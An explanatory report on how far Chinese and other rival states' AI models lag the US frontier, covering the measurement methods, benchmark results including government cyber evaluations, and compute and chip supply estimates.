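# How a lead in frontier AI differs against China, North Korea and other rival states

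## What it means to be months or years ahead

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A few companies based in the United States build them, and people who follow the field usually describe how far behind everyone else is in months or years. By that measure, Chinese developers are some months behind, while Russia, Iran and North Korea are years behind in what each could build itself. People cite these figures in arguments over export controls, military spending and safety rules, often without saying who would have to catch up with what.

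Much of the interest in the gap comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Some writers use a higher standard, such as Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who describe AGI as a hypothetical AI "that could outthink the smartest humans". On either definition, the first country to build AGI could use it to advance science, develop weapons and build better AI, so a head start of a few months might matter more than in most industries.

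### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts little by little until the model produces good output. Making one takes data, skilled people and compute, which is the processing power available to train, test and run models. Each stage of the work needs a different mix of these inputs.

Developers begin with research, testing a new design, data mix or training method on small models and then on larger ones to see whether the gain holds. This exploration takes most of the money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with just under 10% going to the final training runs of its released models. The share was about 12%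 at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that spent far less. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. A rival that can find out which ideas worked may therefore avoid a large part of the original cost, although three companies are too few to show how large.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a model. First, workers collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, which takes a lot of labour. In pre-training, the developer feeds these examples to the model, which gradually picks up the patterns in them. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and no other stage needs so much data and compute at once. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into something useful. People write and grade sample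 answers, and the model practises on mathematics and coding problems whose solutions a computer can check. This stage uses less compute and more human labour, though artificial data is reducing the labour. Since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question, and less from making models bigger.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes part of post-training faster and less expensive. It requires an existing stronger model, so it helps a follower catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

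A finished model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips can hold. Each copy uses compute for as long as it works, and models that reason at length before answering use more. Spending on running models is of the same order as spending on research. Using press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for running its models.

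These stages also explain why lags so often last months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a follower that learned the leader's entire recipe on the day the model came out would still need a training run of perhaps three months. The leader would keep working in the meantime.

### Lead, lag and the two gaps

The leader's lead and the follower's lag are the same gap, which can be measured in calendar time in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two measures can differ greatly.

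Suppose that a leader scores 150 on some scale of capability and has been gaining two points a month, while a follower scores 138. The leader passed 138 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach 150. If it gains only one point a month from now on, that is twelve months. If it gains three points a month, perhaps because copying is easier than inventing, it is four months. The backward-looking gap is the 12-point difference divided by the leader's past speed, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's future speed, so the two gaps are equal only if those speeds are equal.

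The slow follower in this example reaches 150 after a year. By then the leader, at its old pace, has reached 174. It passed 150 twelve months earlier, so the backward-looking gap has grown from six months to twelve. A forward-looking gap is in effect a forecast of what the backward-looking gap will be when the follower reaches the level the leader has today.

Most published figures measure how long ago the leader had the capabilities its rival has now, because predicting when the rival will catch up means guessing at each side's future chips, talent and help from AI itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives both kinds of estimate for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It puts the lag at about five months by the first measure. Its estimates for when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's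 Mythos Preview range from roughly nine to eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch in April.

Both numbers refer to the public frontier, meaning only the models that outsiders know about and can score. Developers use their own models before launching them. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch, so anyone comparing launch dates would have dated the American frontier six weeks too late.

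### Building a model and using one

A state that cannot train any models may still run one that somebody else published last month. Its lag in building, measured by what it could train with its own people, chips and money, might be many years, while its lag in use, measured by the best model it can run or access, might be a few months.

Open-weight models make the difference possible. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers access through an interface that it can shut off. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A state with the hardware to run them should therefore be about four months behind, at most, in the models it can use. Nobody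 can withdraw a model once its weights have been published.

Hardware limits who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill more than a terabyte of memory even after heavy compression. That is too much for a laptop, but a ministry could run it on a few servers of data-centre chips. Smaller open models take longer to match the frontier, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in under a year, through models that fit on a personal computer.

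A state that relies on published model weights depends on companies continuing to release them, and in the spring of 2026 Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States both showed signs of moving towards closed releases. The state also learns little from running a finished model about how to make the next one, which takes experiments, data work and large clusters of chips.

Even when a country trains its own models, it is hard to tell from test scores how far it lags in the ability to build them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the everyday use of American models. A Chinese model's score reflects both parts,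 so if the part from the United States is large, China's lag in building models is longer than the lag in their scores.

### Who leads, and which rivals

According to Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale, every frontier model since 2023 has come from a developer in the United States. The developers mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is partly British. The number of frontier developers depends on what is counted. Mehran Gul wrote in Fortune in November 2026 of three American "frontier champions" facing a changing group of dozens in China, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* listed five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025.

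China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are the usual states to compare with the leader because Washington treats them as its main adversaries. The US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 names competition with these four as the country's main strategic challenge, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026). Only China is included because of its AI. The agencies call it "the most capable competitor" in the field, as Defense One (2026) reported. A list based on skill in AI would be different. France, for example, is home to Mistral, a developer with several models in Epoch AI's data, but Washington does not consider France an adversary. The agencies also judge that selective cooperation among the four adds to the threat from each, as ThePrint's *US annual threat assessment focuses on Iran, Pakistan, China and Russia*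 (2026) noted. This cooperation matters for any lag in use because a weak state may get its models or chips from a stronger partner.

The lead belongs first to companies, and a government does not automatically share in it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Kahl and Mitre observed that American national security agencies had no early access to the newest models and bought technology slowly, while China's policy of fusing civilian and military work gave it an advantage in turning commercial products into military ones. In June 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was still unresolved, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and President Trump had yet to issue an order that might require developers to share new models with the government before release.

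A military that is slow to adopt new models can end up with less advanced AI than a rival's military, even when its own country's companies are ahead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, the American military takes eight months to put a new model to use, and a rival's military takes one. American forces would then be using frontier models from eight months ago, while the rival's forces would be using the equivalent of American frontier models from seven months ago.

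The strongest claims about a lead in AI are that it could give a state a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz's essay on AI races). This requires much more than being the stronger side, as the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq suggest, and whether any lead in AI could provide it is disputed.

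### What a number of months leaves out

A six-month lead now means a bigger difference in capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before it. By Epoch AI's count, the frontier gained about 14 points a year from September 2024. At that pace, a six-month lag equals seven points, compared with about four before the speed-up. This conversion is rough. In 2026, open-weight models lagged by four months and an average of eight points, a difference similar to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, that gain would take nearly seven months. Either the frontier was climbing faster in 2026 than the longer trend implies, or the jumps between releases distort the comparison. In both cases, the lag in months alone would have understated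 the difference.

The number of AI copies each side can run is missing as well. Two countries with equally good models are in unequal positions if one can run a million copies and the other fifty thousand, and scaling01 argues that in a war it would matter a great deal who had the newer and faster chips. MiniMax paid $38 million for compute to run its models in the first three quarters of 2025, and Anthropic was spending at about fifty times that rate. But MiniMax is small even by Chinese standards, and the ratio between the two countries is much lower. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. At that ratio, China could match the best American model and still have only a seventh of the capacity to run it.

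A lag measured on one day also doesn't show whether it is growing or shrinking. A six-month gap could have been a year long last spring, or could grow to a year by next spring. Wang thinks the difference in compute is still widening. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap in capability will narrow much over the next two or three years. It says the gap could grow even if each side's share of the chips stays the same, because the leading companies can set more copies of better models to work on their own research. In April 2026 it judged that benefit noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. Because Chinese developers draw on American models and chips, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, policymakers need to know what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. Today's lag was measured while those companies were going at full speed.

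## How the gap with China is measured

To estimate how many months a Chinese model is behind, an evaluator gives it the same tests as a series of American models, puts the results on one scale, and finds when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Evaluators can make different choices at each step, so estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to a year, sometimes for the same model.

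### From test answers to one scale

The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with gradable answers. A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor measure of ability because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models are tested on all of them. A model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than a stronger model tested on hard ones.

Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the test-takers together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses the simplest version. As CAISI (2026) explained in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each model has a hidden ability θ and each task has a hidden difficulty δ. The chance p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference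 between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them from a table of how 35 models did on the tasks in 16 benchmarks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. A task gets a high difficulty if even strong models fail it, and a model gets a high ability if it solves hard tasks.

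CAISI reports ability in points, and every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 more. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so Opus 4.6 has odds of about 3 to 1 and solves the task about 75% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, its odds are 1 to 9, so Opus 4.6 has odds of about 3 to 9 and a success rate of about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, 460 points above V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by about 14. It would solve the same two tasks about 93% and 61% of the time.

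Epoch AI's ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. As scaling01 explains, Epoch AI estimates the capability a model needs to score 50% on each benchmark, and a slope for how sharply scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a steep slope better distinguishes similar models. CAISI's version has no slope, so it treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones.

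Epoch AI's scores are imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3, with a confidence interval of 139.8 to 153.2. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval covers more than eleven months of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a narrower interval of about six points, or five months.

The last step is to convert the gap in scores into months. A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. The lag is longer if counted from the weaker American model, because it came out earlier. An evaluator can also fit a trend line to each country's record-setting models and measure how many months separate the two lines. Trend lines smooth out chance differences in release timing, but they hide sudden jumps by either side.

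### Measured lags in general capability

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Part of that variation comes from the timing of releases. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four models that scored between 144.6 and 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while the best American score rose to 154. Chinese models made no progress on the index for four months, so the lag grew by four months. It shrinks again when a better Chinese model comes out, so a single measurement depends heavily on its date.

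CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, put the lag at about eight months. The model performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's scores on nine benchmarks explain much of the disagreement.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference (points) |
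|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
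| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and far behind on the other three, which DeepSeek had not included in its own report.

This method is open to several criticisms. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, but two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, contain only one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks carry two fifths of the weight for V4 Pro. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only a subset of the tasks. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which is kept private so that developers cannot train on it. CAISI gave every model the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, although V4 Pro's tokens are much cheaper. A comparison at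 equal cost might have shown a smaller gap. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so a sceptic might suspect it of picking tests unfavourable to Chinese models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which partly answers that suspicion.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the next major Chinese release, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6. The lag may have fallen from eight months to six partly because the tests changed. The scores for GLM-5.2 include no abstract-reasoning benchmark, and abstract reasoning was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

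Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from about ten benchmarks, which placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from those two models gives a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and comparing the national trend lines gives 6.1 months. The uncertainty is larger than the spread between these estimates, because the score's 90% confidence interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to nearly four months of frontier progress.

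scaling01's forward-looking estimates of nine to eleven months rest on an estimated score of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched only to a limited group. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trend lines get there in late December 2026. All these dates assume that recent trends continue.

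### Cyber tests

An overall score can hide large differences between skills, and hacking is the skill that governments have compared most closely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models against older closed ones, giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on these tasks, and got as far on a longer simulated attack as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had shortened from the six to ten months that AISI found for open models through most of 2025.

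That result compares Chinese models with American models from late 2025 and early 2026. It can't show whether Chinese models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which AISI counts among the largest it has seen. The British and American institutes carried out an early test of this in July, when they examined Kimi K3 together.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two exercises. In the first, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

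The other exercise, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flawed version and must build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models averaged 20.

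Kimi K3 often completed the early stages of an attack and failed at the hardest one, so how far behind it is depends on the attacker's goal. It could already be of some use against a small, badly defended company, but it is far behind for someone who needs new ways to take over a browser. The institutes called the results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the safety filters around the American models, so the figures compare what the models can do without those filters, which is more than an ordinary customer could get.

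### Why other scores show near-parity

Other comparisons from the same months suggest that the gap has almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest public American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at building web pages. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, contrary to the usual estimate that it was six to eight months behind.

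Several widely quoted measures of the gap are percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead as of March and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

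The gap between two models can be expressed as a percentage difference in scores or as a lag in months. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, a difference of 6%. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.6 in April 2025, so DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind when it came out. The percentage isn't meaningful on its own because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would be 17% apart.

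On a test with a maximum score, the gap between two models can shrink even when the follower is not catching up. Suppose a follower stays exactly eight months behind a leader, and eight months corresponds to 460 points on CAISI's scale, the difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. If all the tasks on a test are equally difficult and the follower solves 50% of them, the leader solves 93%, a gap of 43 percentage points. Eight months later the follower solves 93% and the leader 99.5%, a gap of about six points. After another eight months the gap is under one point, because the test has become too easy to distinguish the two models.

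The size of the measured gap depends on the test. In 2026, V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's competition mathematics benchmarks. In CAISI's December 2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 89.3% on a broad knowledge test where GPT-5 scored 89.8%, but 40% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

A fall from 15% to 3% shows that Chinese models improved on the tasks tested. Estimating how much time they gained would require knowing how hard the remaining tasks are and when American models first reached the same score.

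### What biases the estimates, and in which direction

The choice of benchmarks can make the estimated gap longer or shorter. When scaling01 measured Kimi K3 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the backward-looking gap was about a month and a half, compared with about five months on the ECI. Tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is strongest at coding. It matched the best American models at programming graphics chips but trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A company that picks its own tests will usually make its lag look shorter. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included 24 on vision and agent work and none on hacking, biology or long documents.

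Developers can also shorten the measured lag by training models on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises scores more than underlying ability. American companies can do this too, so it biases the estimate only if Chinese companies do it more or gain more from it. The results for V4 Pro suggest that they do, because the model lags by two months on the tests DeepSeek chose and by eight months on CAISI's. But part of that difference may come from which tests were chosen, and part from real weaknesses in the skills that the private tests measure.

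Unreleased American models also make the lag look too short, but their effect depends on the kind of gap. If an American company waited two months to release a model, and a Chinese company released its equivalent immediately, the true backward-looking gap is two months longer than the gap between the release dates. If both companies waited two months, the delays cancel out. scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the gap.

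An unreleased model far above the follower's level lengthens the forward-looking gap but does not change the backward-looking one. RANE (2026) noted that the rankings that put Kimi K3 near the top left out Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it publicly. CAISI had access to it, and in its ExploitBench results from early July, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the best public American model it tested scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Leaving out Mythos Preview would have made the American lead look about half as large on that test, but would have made almost no difference on PortBench.

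scaling01 suspected in July that American companies were holding back still stronger models. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). That fits the suspicion, though it does not show which of these models already existed in July.

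Some errors make the lag look too long. A model's score depends on how well the tester sets it up, and American evaluators may know less about how to set up Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a short instruction that Z.ai recommends. AISI says it made no special effort to optimise the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. These errors seem smaller than the six-month difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's assessments of V4 Pro, so estimates of the lag based on public benchmarks and release dates are more likely to be too short than too long.

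### Estimates from autumn 2026

The newest figures are mostly judgements and forecasts. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China three to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese summary from September. Zhang Yaqin, the founder of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily in October that the gap was about two to three months, or roughly one generation of models.

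In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. This is a prediction, so it doesn't contradict Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure or the five-month lag measured for Kimi K3 in July.

Reports from inside the companies give the prediction some support. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies.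 Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

Delays this long would be enough to produce a nine-month lag. A model that is five months behind at release is nine months behind four months later, unless a better one replaces it. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each five months behind at release, its lag would reach 11 months just before each new release, or 17 months if releases were a year apart. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's if DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai released something better between Moonshot's releases. Z.ai's earlier trend implied that it would match Mythos Preview by the end of December, but the delay to GLM-5.5 makes that less likely.

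## How a shortage of computing power becomes a delay

Moonshot has warned that its releases would slow without computing power from abroad. A rough estimate of the delay caused by a given shortage requires only how many times more compute the leader has and how fast the leader's compute is growing.

### A formula for the lag

Better software lets a developer train an equally good model on fewer chips. Analysts therefore often count effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G every year, and that an equally skilled follower has 1/k of it. L years ago, the leader had 1/G^L of what it has today. The follower matches that earlier leader when G^L = k, so the lag in years is

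L = ln k / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula is an illustration and has not been fitted to data. It treats capability as if it depended on effective compute alone.

The result depends heavily on G. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. Epoch AI found that the largest single data centre has grown at the same pace since August 2024. Both figures cover hardware only. If software also became three times as efficient each year, G would be about 10. For G to be 16, software would have to become almost five times as efficient each year.

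| Follower's compute | G = 3.3 (hardware only) | G = 10 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the leader's (k = 10) | 23 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| One thousandth (k = 1,000) | 5.8 years | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| One hundred-thousandth (k = 100,000) | 9.6 years | 5 years | 4.2 years |

The lag grows much more slowly than the shortage. At G = 16, each tenfold increase in the shortage adds ten months to the lag, so a follower with a thousandth of the leader's compute is only three times as far behind as one with a tenth.

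The lag stays constant if both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, even though the leader adds far more chips each year. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year and the follower's by a smaller factor H, the lag lengthens by 1 − ln H / ln G years every year. With G = 16 and H = 8, it lengthens by three months a year, so a follower that starts ten months behind would be 22 months behind after four years.

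These backward-looking gaps measure how long ago the leader had the compute the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current compute, which depends on how fast the follower's compute grows. It equals ln k / ln H years, where k is the leader's compute divided by the follower's and H is the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 13 months if its compute grows eightfold a year and more than three years if it doubles each year.

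The formula gives roughly the right lag for China. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that many Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of the frontier companies. That implies a lag of ten months at G = 16, compared with a measured average of seven. A seven-month lag would correspond to a fivefold shortage. Distillation could account for the difference, because it replaces some of the missing compute. This is a weak test, because a different choice of G would change the prediction. Epoch AI also thinks that the ratio of compute between the two countries has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

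### Where the formula fails

The formula gives a lag for any follower, however few chips it has, but training a frontier model requires a minimum number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels the figure speculative. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged 30% of that speed, 10,000 of them would need about four months for a training run of GPT-5's size. A thousand would need three and a half years, and a hundred would need 35 years. No sensible developer would start a run that long, because better designs would overtake it well before it finished. A state with a thousand chips can train small models, but it cannot train one on GPT-5's scale until it gets more chips.

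The follower may also lack know-how. If its methods need ten times as much compute for the same result, it is as far behind as an equally skilled follower with a tenth of its chips, which adds another ten months at G = 16. Skill can also work in the follower's favour. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 were released within a month of each other in early 2025. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much training compute but scored slightly lower, 138.7 against 139.3. DeepSeek had worked out how to train a model to reason at length, which raised scores far more than most innovations do. Other companies soon did the same, so the advantage was temporary.

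Growth is also less steady than a single G implies. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier, yet it scored 24 points higher. Most of that improvement must have come from better methods and data. A follower's chip supply can also change suddenly. If a new export rule halved its compute, the lag given by the formula would grow by three months at G = 16, or seven months at G = 3.3. The delay would appear only gradually, as the follower's next models came out late or weaker than planned.

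### How much compute the United States and China have

Estimates of the compute gap at the end of 2026 range from about 6:1 to more than 25:1, depending on what analysts count.

| What is compared | Ratio | Lag implied at G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms | about 6 | 8 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined | over 10 | over 10 months |
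| The largest American data centre and one of the largest in China | about 18 | 13 months |
| Nvidia's chip output in 2026 and Huawei's | about 25 | 14 months |

The estimate of six comes from Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, and is close to Dan Wang's figure of seven. The estimate is much lower than the ratio of chip output because Chinese companies don't depend on Huawei alone. They own older Nvidia chips, buy some newer ones under licence, smuggle others and rent more in foreign data centres. The ratio for a single company can be higher than the national one because China divides its compute among many developers.

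The data centres are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that Horinger has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 27 November, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

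Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. The world's largest data centre was already that size in August 2024, so China's lag on this measure is about two years, much longer than the lag in its models. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger's size relative to it will have fallen to about 2% by then. But Horinger is only one site, and Chinese developers have trained models on Nvidia chips elsewhere.

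### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is the best guide to what China could do without foreign chips. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many eight-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, according to a report by Epoch AI on Huawei's plans. That puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia. In the less precise four-bit arithmetic that newer chips offer, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950. If an Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 delivers only 3.4 times as much computing per dollar.

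American controls on chipmaking machines cause much of this difference. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half the density that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can offer Nvidia. Huawei can use larger pieces of silicon, or more of them in each chip, but larger pieces contain more defects, so more of the output is wasted.

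A shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. A fast processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, so leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year, with memory from four sources.

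| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, slower than HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory. The estimate of how many use Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume in late November, and Huawei had not named the supplier of the HBM in its own chips.

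Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have that of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States this year, according to David Feith in a text published by the Hudson Institute. Huawei can't meet demand at home and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

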